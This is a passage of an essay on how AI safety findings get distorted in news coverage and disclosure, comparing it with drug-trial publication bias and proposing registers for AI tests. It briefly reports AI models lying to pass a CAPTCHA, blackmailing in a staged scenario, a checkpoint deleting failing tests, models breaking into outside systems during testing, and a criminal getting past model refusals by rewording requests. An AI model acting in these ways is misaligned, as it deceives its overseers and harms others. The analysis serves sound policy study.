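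Messages became shorter and less accurate as they passed along a chain. They also diverged between chains, so people receiving versions of the same articles heard quite different things. Participants passed on their sense of how dangerous triclosan was more faithfully than they passed on the facts. They reshaped the message to fit what they already thought, which then influenced the next person. In computer simulations of this process, small initial leanings grew more extreme along the chain, even when the original message contradicted them.

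In the experiment, whether retelling made things sound better or worse depended on what people in the chain already believed. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) found a more consistent negative slant. As balanced information passed along similar chains, the messages contained more negative statements, especially on a topic that people dread. Showing some participants the original balanced text again partway along did little to correct the bias.

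The CAPTCHA story looks much like one of these chains. The retellings got shorter and diverged, until one writer said the model had lied because it was told to and another said it had lied to save itself. Both versions fitted what readers might already have believed about AI.

Unlike the participants in the experiment, journalists can go back to the source, as they did for the better accounts of Mythos and of CAISI's count. This should make news more accurate than a chain of ten conversations, at least where the source is public. But each participant also had only one listener, whereas on the internet a frightening version may reach a million people while a dull, accurate one reaches a hundred. The experiment did not reproduce this difference in reach, so it could understate the drift.

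### Where exaggeration in the news begins

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) looked for where health news goes wrong. They collected 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, the scientific papers behind them, and 668 news stories that followed. They checked whether the releases and the news went further than the papers in three respects.

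| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers than the paper gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A claim of cause where the paper found only a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A conclusion about people from research on animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

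Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was already in the universities' own releases. For causal claims, if exaggerated and accurate releases get equal coverage, the share of news stories that exaggerate is roughly 39% (0.33 × 81% + 0.67 × 18%). About 27 of those 39 percentage points come from stories that followed an exaggerated release. If every release had been accurate, and if journalists simply follow the release, the share would have fallen to 18%. Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage.

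The study was observational, so it can't establish that exaggeration in press releases causes exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may both be inclined to exaggerate certain studies. A replication by Bratton and colleagues (2019), using press releases from 2014 and 2015, found the same link for causal claims and for conclusions about humans drawn from animal research, but not for advice.

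Adams and colleagues (2019) tested how press releases affect news headlines in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with nine British press offices and 312 releases. When a release's headline matched the strength of the evidence, 60% of news headlines did too, against 32% when it did not. Those figures group releases by what the press offices actually wrote. The gap is much smaller between the randomly assigned groups, at 56% against 52%, partly because the offices often departed from their assigned wording. The trial found no sign that careful headlines and claims reduced a release's news coverage.

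For AI, the system card and the launch post serve as the press release. The developer writes them, has an interest in how they sound, and supplies most of what reporters know. The CAPTCHA story fits Sumner's pattern because the most important omissions were in OpenAI's card. The Mythos confusion fits too, with AISI as the source. The blackmail story fits less well, since Anthropic stated the conditions and the headline writers dropped them. Sumner and colleagues also found cases like this, with between 10% and 18% of stories exaggerating when the release had not. Extending a finding from a staged scenario to an office is also much like extending one from animals to people.

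The percentages do not apply to AI findings, for which nobody has done a comparable count. Outsiders could not do one for confidential findings, because the method requires comparing the news with a full scientific paper. When a developer summarises a private report, they have only the summary. A university press office wants research to sound important, but a developer may have incentives to exaggerate a finding or to play it down, so outsiders also cannot assume that the summary is slanted in a particular direction.

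Still, the trial suggests that developers and evaluators could try putting the main condition in the same sentence as the number, which takes little effort. "84% of runs, in a scenario that allowed only blackmail or replacement" is harder to shorten misleadingly than a percentage on one page and its explanation on the next. A post that named the checkpoint in its first line would probably have prevented much of the argument about Mythos.

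Many people now get such documents through an AI model's summary, which adds another retelling. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalise more broadly than the research did. They repeated results without their conditions, the same error that caused the damage in 2023. Those models are now old, and their successors may do better.

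## Overreaction and underreaction

A distorted account of a finding does most of its harm when people act on it, or when they ignore something they should have acted on. People overreact when their response is stronger than the full evidence turns out to support, and underreact when it is weaker. Nobody can be sure of either at the time, because much of the evidence isn't available yet.

To judge fairly whether people overreacted or underreacted, reviewers need a record, made at the time, of what people believed, how sure they were, what they did and what they spent or gave up to do it. They can later compare that record with newer evidence. Memory is unreliable, because after a quiet year many people who were alarmed will remember having been calm.

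The record should also keep different claims separate. "This model writes better attack code than the last one" and "this model can break into any bank" need different evidence, and the first can easily be true of a model that is far from capable of the second.

### Why a quiet year proves little

Precautions can prevent the harm that would have shown they were needed. Suppose a developer gives a dangerous model only to people who defend software, and they use it to fix thousands of flaws. If no wave of attacks follows, the warning may have been wrong, or the fixes it prompted may have prevented the attacks.

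A year without a major attack is only weak evidence that a model is harmless, and it is weaker still if precautions were taken. In a hypothetical example, an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If it is dangerous, the chance of a major attack within a year is 50% without precautions and 10% with them. If it is harmless, the chance is 2% either way. After a year with no attack, the observer should lower the probability of danger from 50% to about 34% if there were no precautions, but only to about 48% if there were.

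Better evidence comes from things the precautions do not affect, such as whether the flaws a developer reported are real, whether other testers get similar scores, and what happens to people without protection.

A decision can also be right given the evidence available at the time and still turn out stronger than necessary. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, for example, was arguably sensible for a few days, though later evidence supported a milder response.

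### What people believed about Mythos Preview in April

Anthropic published its claims in unusual detail. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, released on the day of the announcement, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Their clearest evidence was the number of working exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack) that each model produced from flaws in the Firefox browser. The older Claude Opus 4.6 produced only two in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

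Outsiders could check little of the rest, because Anthropic withheld details of the more than 99% of flaws that had no fix yet. The claim to have found thousands of serious flaws was also partly an extrapolation from 198 of the model's reports that professional contractors had checked. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. On the same day, the head of the Anthropic team that ran these tests spoke of "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). He meant the number the model could find, not the number it had found, but a hurried reader would probably miss the difference.

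For each of several undisclosed flaws and exploits, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic published a hash, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the document in April. A matching hash doesn't show that an older model would have missed the flaw.

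Officials in several countries quickly met banks to discuss the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), which carried Reuters' reporting. Some public accounts went well beyond what Anthropic had claimed. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, described Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth".

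### What the tests supported

In AISI's test, Mythos Preview completely took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, and that its performance against well-defended ones was uncertain. The score may also be too low, since the model was still improving when it reached the limit of AISI's computing budget.

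In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests, most of them about writing exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. If the 7-month estimate is right, a model as good at writing exploits as Mythos Preview would have arrived by about November anyway. Defenders had less time than they expected, which is a good reason to hurry, but the model was not a break with earlier progress.

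Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because no suitable test existed and people had also searched much harder. Epoch thought the practical gain probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, which would save people a lot of checking.

Firefox gives a slightly cleaner comparison because it is one piece of software. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports about 25 security fixes a month in 2025, about 65 a month in February and March, when the search used Opus 4.6, and 423 in April. He attributes somewhat over 230 of the April fixes to Mythos Preview. Both models seem to have made a large difference, though nobody held the amount of searching constant.

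### The curl scan and the flaws that came later

The sceptics' favourite example is curl, in which Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. The program's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of free access to the model, waited for weeks, and eventually got a report from somebody who had run the scan for him. In Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he describes how the report listed five "confirmed" flaws and how his team rejected four of them after some hours of work. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counted all four as false alarms.)

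Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". Earlier AI tools had led to between two and three hundred bug fixes in curl, but he acknowledged that those tools had been used when the easy bugs were still unfixed, and that Mythos might do better on other software.

Curl's later releases make it an awkward example for both sides. The project had published 188 security flaws in its whole history up to May. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, a community effort after the Mythos scan led to fixes for 18 more, a record for a single release. The next release fixed nine, and Stenberg (2026) announced another 22 for October, for a total of 49 across three releases. The October group includes the first flaw since 2023 that the project has rated "high" severity.

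The May scan evidently missed many flaws, which supports Stenberg's view that the model was not exceptional. But one reassuring explanation for the scan's short list of findings, that curl had almost no flaws left to find, now looks wrong. AI probably helped find many of the later flaws, since Stenberg had already written in May that the researchers sending him reports were using it extensively.

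The maintainers refused all reports of security flaws during July because the reports had been crowding out their other work. Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. A response to AI hacking that finds more flaws without paying anyone to fix them can exhaust the people it depends on.

### The sceptics and their critics

Sceptics in the security industry mostly accepted that the model was good. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, told Reuters that it was "a real technical advance" but that the response went beyond what anyone knew about the model's effect in the field. A researcher with early access said that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle for months if not years, and that the hard part was checking and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, pointed out that criminals already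 complete some ransomware attacks in under an hour and that most threats do not involve AI at all. All three are quoted in the Insurance Journal article.

Wiblin, who thought it was 50/50 whether people had overstated the model's abilities, gave the best replies. If cheaper models can also find serious flaws, as some sceptics argue, more people can find them and the danger is greater. A bank deciding how fast to install updates needs to know what AI can do, not how far one product leads another. He also thought the lack of a visible disaster was weak evidence, because safeguards might be working, criminals might be slow to adopt new tools, and victims might not have noticed yet.

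But he withdrew the line about breaking into almost any computer. Only the best state hackers have shown they can get into iPhones remotely. A model may also find a serious flaw in every operating system without being able to combine enough flaws to get in.

Much of this argument comes from people answering different questions. Anyone deciding whether to restrict Mythos in particular needs to know how it compares with older models, but that comparison hardly matters to people deciding whether to improve their own defences.

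### What has come out since June

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both on sale since late 2025. His own security was so poor that investigators found his CV on a server he was using for attacks. He often gave the models vague instructions and let them work out the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 objected once and Opus 4.5 nine times. Each time, he got past the objection by rewording the request and insisting he had permission.

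Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, nearly all of which involved the company's ordinary models, not Mythos or Fable. This is some evidence against the idea that wider access would quickly bring a wave of attacks. The evidence is limited because Fable 5 had strong safeguards, few people had access to Mythos, and Anthropic can describe only the misuse it caught.

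Other evidence counts against complacency. In July it emerged that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real outside systems during the developers' own tests, so their hacking skill carries over from simulations to at least some real targets. That same month, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack once, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws. That figure is the company's own count and is not for Mythos alone, but it makes April's claim of "thousands" easier to believe.

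Based on this evidence, giving defenders a head start was reasonable. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at writing exploits as a main reason for the limited release, and that claim has held up best. The meetings with banks took little effort and concerned a real problem. The belief that one model could break into nearly anything was an overreaction, and it drew attention away from what a mediocre criminal could already do with the models on sale.

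### A one-word change and an eleven-month gap

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a test case for overreaction. The 186-page report is best known for changing the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had changed the rating to allow for uncertainty.

The same report disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that stop Claude from helping people make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk with the models and rate their answers for training. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the logging, so no reviewer saw the exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often without checks that could have stopped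 even a less capable attacker.

Of ten accounts of the report from news sites, newsletters and blogs, only The Next Web's led with the gap. Most news coverage opened with the rating or with "Model 2", an unreleased model somewhat stronger than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) and the Chinese trade site CBINEWS's *Anthropic披露最强未发布模型Model 2* (2026) both opened this way and did not mention the gap. The gap was also missing from the headlines and openings of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) and the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents.

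Specialists did somewhat better. The day after the report came out, the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentioned the gap in its second paragraph. The newsletter writer thezvi gave the full numbers in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but in one paragraph of a very long review. An item on the brokerage site Webull mentioned missing biological safeguards in a sentence or two but didn't give the scale. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* said it would leave out the weapons section.

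These ten are not a random sample, and three of them share one reading of the report, including its mistake. SC Media credits SiliconANGLE, and CBINEWS follows the same outline. All three describe "Threat Model 2" as covering smaller hazards, and SC Media and CBINEWS put the raised rating under that label. The rating concerned catastrophic harm, and Anthropic listed it under "Autonomy threat model 1: Misalignment in high-stakes settings".

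Reporters understandably preferred the rating, because it sums up a long argument in one word and can be compared with February's. The gap was in section 4.5.8.2.2.

### Whether the quiet response was a mistake

Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during those months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors attacked the model on purpose. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate attacks. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful use. Most of the conversations were also short, and real help with a weapon would probably take sustained work.

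This is fairly reassuring, but less so for the deliberate attacks on the model. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of its vendors, and that a job attacking the model would have been enough. Such a person's requests would have looked most normal among the deliberate attacks, and staff read the fewest of those. There is no evidence that any of the 378 were bad, but if staff drew their 30 from them, finding nothing would rule out, with 95% confidence, only that more than about 35 were.

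Judged by the harm done, the gap may have received about the right amount of attention, but it deserved more as evidence of how well a developer knows its own safeguards. Anthropic itself wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. It also retroactively raised its February rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low" because the February report had not considered the contractor platforms.

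External reviewers also focused elsewhere. METR's October reviews covered the report's sections on automated research and, in the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, misalignment. The trust that oversees Anthropic can order an external review of the whole report, but thezvi noted that it had not done so and thought it should next time. The response of August 2026 was probably an underreaction, and it will look like a clear one if another gap of this kind turns up, at Anthropic or at a rival that never looked for one.

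Reporters are interested in the subject. Less than a month later, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* gave national coverage to researchers whom Anthropic had blocked for using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. Unlike the gap, which involved only a wrong setting, that story had suspects.

The two cases support complaints of both hype and neglect. In the spring, people made both errors at once by fearing one restricted model more than the criminals who were using ordinary ones. The two cases cannot show which error is more common.

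### Do unfulfilled warnings make people stop listening?

AI developers have warned about their models before. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. People who remember this and then see Mythos arrive without a catastrophe may well ignore the next warning.

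Weather researchers have studied this problem using casualty data. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared places with different shares of false alarms, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the share was one standard deviation higher. However, places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the comparison missed.

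Surveys have found less evidence that false alarms make people ignore warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they would take shelter. People had little idea what that share was and tended to overestimate the warnings' accuracy. They may respond differently to a real warning than they say they would in a survey, which could explain part of the disagreement.

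AI warnings are harder to check than tornado warnings, which people can judge within the hour. A warning that a model "could" enable an attack gives no date by which the attack should have happened, so people may call it false far too early, or its author may never admit that it was wrong.

Most low-probability warnings should not come true. If a developer issues five independent warnings, each with a 10% chance of coming true, there is a 59% chance that none will. A listener who took each warning to mean a 60% chance would expect that outcome only 1% of the time, and would reasonably decide that the developer cannot be trusted, even though its estimates were correct.

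Stating a probability helps people respond to warnings. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change whether they followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. Epoch AI's estimate of "7 months, probably between 3 and 13" includes a range that shows readers how wrong it might be, which a change in rating from "very low" to "low" does not.

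## Comparison with clinical trials

Nobody outside the AI companies can count the safety tests that stay private, but researchers have counted the unpublished trials for some drugs. Drug companies, like AI developers, pay for most of the tests on their own products, and for decades they largely chose which results to send to medical journals. If favourable results are more likely to be published, the result is a selection effect that medical researchers call publication bias. Since about 2000, regulators and journal editors have tried several remedies, with mixed success.

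### How a trial result reaches a doctor

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. A trial result usually goes through four stages:

1. Before the trial, the company sends the FDA a protocol. It fixes the methods and the primary outcome, which is the measurement that will decide whether the drug worked.
2. After the trial, the company submits the results and the raw data, and FDA statisticians check the analysis.
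3. The FDA either approves the drug and publishes its reviews, or sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why it cannot approve the drug in its current form.
4. The company or its researchers write an article, and a journal's editors decide whether to print it. Doctors and reporters rely mainly on these articles.

The FDA has long presumed that "the mere existence of a marketing application" is confidential, but it now plans to drop that presumption, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. METR protects the same kind of secret by using animal codenames for unreleased models. Until 2025 the FDA also kept most rejection letters private, so the public learned little about a rejected drug beyond what the company chose to announce.

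### What the FDA's files showed

The FDA's files let researchers compare the results of companies' drug trials with what doctors read about them in journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) makes this comparison for 74 trials of 12 FDA-approved antidepressants. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, but 48 of the 51 trials published in journals (94%) appeared positive.

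Of the 38 positive trials, 37 were published. The FDA judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only three were published in line with the FDA's judgment. The 11 trials presented as positive had shown no significant benefit on their primary outcome. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and two gave more prominence to a more favorable one.

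Missing trials and favourable write-ups inflated the share of trials that looked positive by about the same amount. If the journals had printed the same 51 trials but reported each one as the FDA judged it, 37 (73%) would have looked positive. The missing trials therefore raised that share from 51% to 73%, and the write-ups raised it further to 94%.

The drugs still beat placebos in the FDA's data, but by less than doctors reading the journals would have thought. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit as the difference between the drug and placebo groups in standard deviations (the effect size), which was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals. The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or editors had turned them down. They looked only at approved drugs, so their count does not cover trials of drugs that did not win approval.

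Medical devices had a similar problem. *The many problems of the research enterprise* (BMJ, 2015) describes a search that found only about half of the trials behind 106 cardiovascular devices had been published. In 11% of the primary outcomes that the researchers compared, the published result differed substantially from the one in the FDA's records.

### What changed after registration

In 2004 an international group of medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. Registration lets outsiders learn that a trial exists before anybody knows its results. The editors had no legal power, but the next year registration rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials in the United States.

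*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 others (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). They exaggerated the effect size by 0.05, half as much as for the older drugs.

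The 2022 study lists a registry number for each trial that had one, so the 15 negative trials can be sorted by whether they were registered.

| Negative trials | Published as negative | Published as positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a registry number (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Without a registry number (7) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Every registered trial was published, but the company behind two of them combined them in a single article, changed the method of handling patients who dropped out, and led with a positive result. On these numbers, registration seems to work well against trials going unpublished but less well against favourable write-ups.

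Fifteen trials are too few to prove this. Five of the six unpublished trials also concerned one drug, vilazodone, so a single company's habits could explain much of the pattern. Attitudes were also changing independently of the new rules. Turner and colleagues think the rules played a major role, but say that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement without them. They also note that many journals that claim to require registration still publish trials that were registered late or never.

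### A register of AI tests

An AI register could work much like a clinical trial register. The developer or evaluator would make an entry before the evaluator receives the checkpoint. The entry would give the ability under test, the tools the model may use, whether its safeguards are on, the number of attempts, and the score that would count as worrying.

The number of attempts is easy to overlook. A model that completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, but 100 times in a row less than 1% of the time. If the register shows that an evaluator planned 100 attempts, a system card that reports ten failures in ten attempts will not reassure readers.

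It is harder to say who would enforce registration. Developers publish system cards on their own websites, so they don't need the approval that researchers need from a journal. Evaluators could agree among themselves to refuse unregistered tests, much as the editors did with trials. But they have more to lose than an editor who rejects one paper, because a developer they turn away may deny them access to its models for years. Government testers could insist on registration with less risk of losing access, and a legislature could require it of everyone.

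If an evaluator found in March that a checkpoint deleted failing tests, a register would show that somebody had tested the checkpoint and that no result followed. Readers could then ask about the missing result, but they would not learn from the register what the fault was.

A register would help even less with findings that nobody planned to look for. Anthropic found its models' break-ins to outside systems by searching old transcripts, and a register would not have listed any test of that behaviour. Drug trials handle surprises separately, by recording side effects whether or not anyone predicted them. The nearest equivalent for AI is the duty under the new state laws to report safety incidents to officials.

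### Posting the results

The 2007 law also required companies and universities to post the results of many trials on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of the trial's main completion date. Compliance was poor for years. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that only 41% had met the deadline and 64% had posted results at all.

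The law allows fines for late results, but by the time of the 2022 antidepressant study, the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. Turner and colleagues blame an apparent lack of political will. Large potential fines evidently deter little when nobody expects to pay them, and the same could be true of the maximum fines in AI laws.

A one-year deadline would be too late for AI tests, because a model's successor may come out first. A better rule would require the results on the day of release. Unreleased checkpoints would need a separate deadline, perhaps a few months after the test, because otherwise the March fault would never be disclosed. The posted result could be as short as "Deleted failing tests in 12 of 200 attempts; corrected in the released version," which would not reveal trade secrets or help attackers.

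Outsiders can retest a released AI model within days, while retesting a drug takes years and hundreds of patients. An AI developer therefore gains less by hiding a bad result that any customer could reproduce. Compulsory posting would matter most for results that customers cannot reproduce, such as those from tests with the safeguards off and tests of models that only the developer's staff use.

### Opening the full reports

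Journal articles and registry entries summarize a trial and leave out a lot. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* compared them with clinical study reports, the long documents that companies write for regulators. The study reports gave complete information on 86% of the outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, symptoms and side effects, while journals and registries together did so for 39%. Even perfect compliance with the posting rules would therefore leave readers without much of the evidence.

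The European Medicines Agency (EMA) began publishing such reports, with redactions, in 2016, and Health Canada followed in 2019. The EMA suspended most of its programme at the end of 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam, and restarted it in 2023 for drugs with new active ingredients.

The European rules on redaction are more useful for AI than the reports themselves. A company must justify each passage it wants to remove as commercially confidential, and the EMA makes the final decision (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*). With Anthropic's risk reports, METR may comment on the redactions, but Anthropic decides. Under the European procedure, Anthropic would have had to persuade somebody else before removing most of METR's best evidence from the November assessment.

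An AI developer may well have a stronger case for withholding details than a drug company does. A patent usually protects a new drug even after rivals have read the trial reports, but AI developers rely much more on secrecy, and rivals can copy a training method once they know it. An AI version of the European Medicines Agency's rule on publishing trial reports would probably produce shorter documents with more redactions, though with a better guarantee that each redaction was necessary.

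Regulators also tend to publish less about failures. The EMA usually explains refusals and withdrawn applications, but Health Canada has disclosed less. *New drug submissions in Canada* found 11 cases between December 2015 and the end of 2022 in which a company withdrew its submission for a new drug after Health Canada had identified deficiencies serious enough to prevent approval. Health Canada generally gave few or no details of what was wrong.

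The main obstacle for AI is that no regulator holds a complete file that could be made public. The FDA's file is complete because companies submit protocols before they run trials, so they cannot later hide a trial or switch its primary outcome unnoticed. The EU's AI Office comes closest among AI regulators, but the reports it receives under the code of practice describe tests that developers have already chosen and run. CAISI and AISI know about their own tests and whatever else developers volunteer. If any of these bodies published everything it had, readers would learn a great deal, but they still could not calculate a figure like Turner's 51%.

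### Rejection letters and press releases

Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, and his colleagues compared the agency's private rejection letters with what companies told the public. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015) covers 61 letters that the FDA first sent between August 2008 and June 2013. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 the release matched nothing in the letter. Overall, the releases matched 93 of the letters' 687 separate statements (14%).

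Companies were more open about some subjects than others. When the FDA wanted a new trial for safety or effectiveness, 59% of companies said so, possibly because investors would soon have noticed the delay and the cost. But in seven letters, the FDA reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one press release mentioned this.

Companies said even less when the FDA refused to review an application. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues found in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021) that applicants had disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 5% of the reasons in them.

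A developer's summary of an evaluator's private report is quite similar to these press releases, because few readers will see the original. The summaries may be much better than the drug companies' were, since evaluators often check them for accuracy. But an accurate summary can still leave out 86% of what the evaluator wrote, and nobody has published a count of how much these summaries omit.

AISI could do such a count, because it has its own private reports and can read the system cards, just as Lurie's team could read both the letters and the press releases. The count would take little work, and AISI could avoid revealing dangerous details by publishing only the totals, without naming a model or describing a fault. It might still need the developers' consent.

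### The FDA publishes its letters

In July 2025, ten years after Lurie's study, the FDA began to release the letters themselves, starting with more than 200. Eglovitch (2025) pointed out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that all of them concerned drugs the FDA later approved, and that most were already public. The September release was more significant, because its 89 letters concerned pending or withdrawn applications. The FDA also promised to publish new letters promptly, with trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details removed.

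The policy affected at least one company's behaviour, since a company has little to gain by hiding a rejection letter that it expects the regulator to publish. When the FDA rejected Disc's drug for a rare disease in February 2026, Disc published the letter alongside its own announcement, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. None of the companies in Lurie's study had done that.

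But the policy has been unstable. The FDA paused the releases in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company for more involvement by companies and fuller redaction. In July, days after confirming the pause, it posted 14 more letters (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, 2026). By 12 November it appeared to have paused again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026).

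Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations (Eglovitch, 2026, *Expert*). The agency has asked Congress for explicit authority to publish them.

Staffing is another problem. In Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, Josh Morrison, who runs the non-profit 1Day Sooner, recalls that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb favoured publishing the letters but decided against it. Gottlieb later explained that the obstacle was the number of staff needed to redact them, not the industry's objections. Redaction would be a greater burden for CAISI, which has a small budget, than for the FDA.

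AI has few rejection letters to publish because governments do not normally approve models before release. The closest example is the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, which did not specify the danger. Publishing such letters would help only if officials had to include their reasons. Evaluators could also publish their private letters to developers after a model's release. That would reveal the March fault if the letter covered the March checkpoint and the developer could not redact the whole passage.

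The FDA's experience suggests that any such rule should be written into law. Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed the letters policy, has left, and an agency that publishes voluntarily can stop. CAISI's public reports were no better protected in June.

### Tests without a fixed protocol

A drug trial tests one substance at set doses from start to finish. An AI developer may change the model every week, and evaluators often decide what to try next after seeing what the model just did. These differences make it hard to write a protocol in advance and would make the strictest version of advance registration a mistake.

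A drug trial estimates an average effect, while many AI tests check whether a particular failure is possible. If a drug company tries 20 analyses and reports only the one that favours its drug, the result is probably due to chance. But an evaluator who finds a working jailbreak on the 900th attempt has found a real jailbreak, and it should not be ignored because the protocol allowed for only 500 attempts. Readers still need to know about the other 899 attempts, since they show how hard the jailbreak was to find.

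Evaluators could register a fixed set of tests and report the results separately from those of an open-ended search. The fixed tests would show whether a model is more dangerous than the last one, and the search would show what a determined attacker might find. The search results would still be easy to report selectively, but a register could at least record that the search took place and how long it lasted.

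*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a way to cope with rapid changes in models. ("P-hacking" means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.) The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026, they registered their protocol and a rule for which future models would count. They then ran the protocol on six models that came out later, starting with Grok 4.20. They could not have adjusted it to suit those models, because nobody outside the developers could use them when the protocol was registered.

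An evaluator could do the same with dangerous abilities by registering one protocol and applying it to every checkpoint that meets the rule. But such a protocol goes out of date quickly, and an evaluator who used only last year's tools would underestimate what attackers could do now. Reissuing the protocol every few months, and running the old and new versions side by side once, would limit the problem.

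Since publishing the questions could spoil the test, the register could hold a general description of the tasks and a hash of the full set, like the hashes Anthropic published for undisclosed software flaws. The hash would later prove that the evaluator had not swapped the tasks after seeing the results. A second evaluator would still have to inspect the tasks in private, because the hash would not show whether they were any good.

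### Proposals for AI research and model reports

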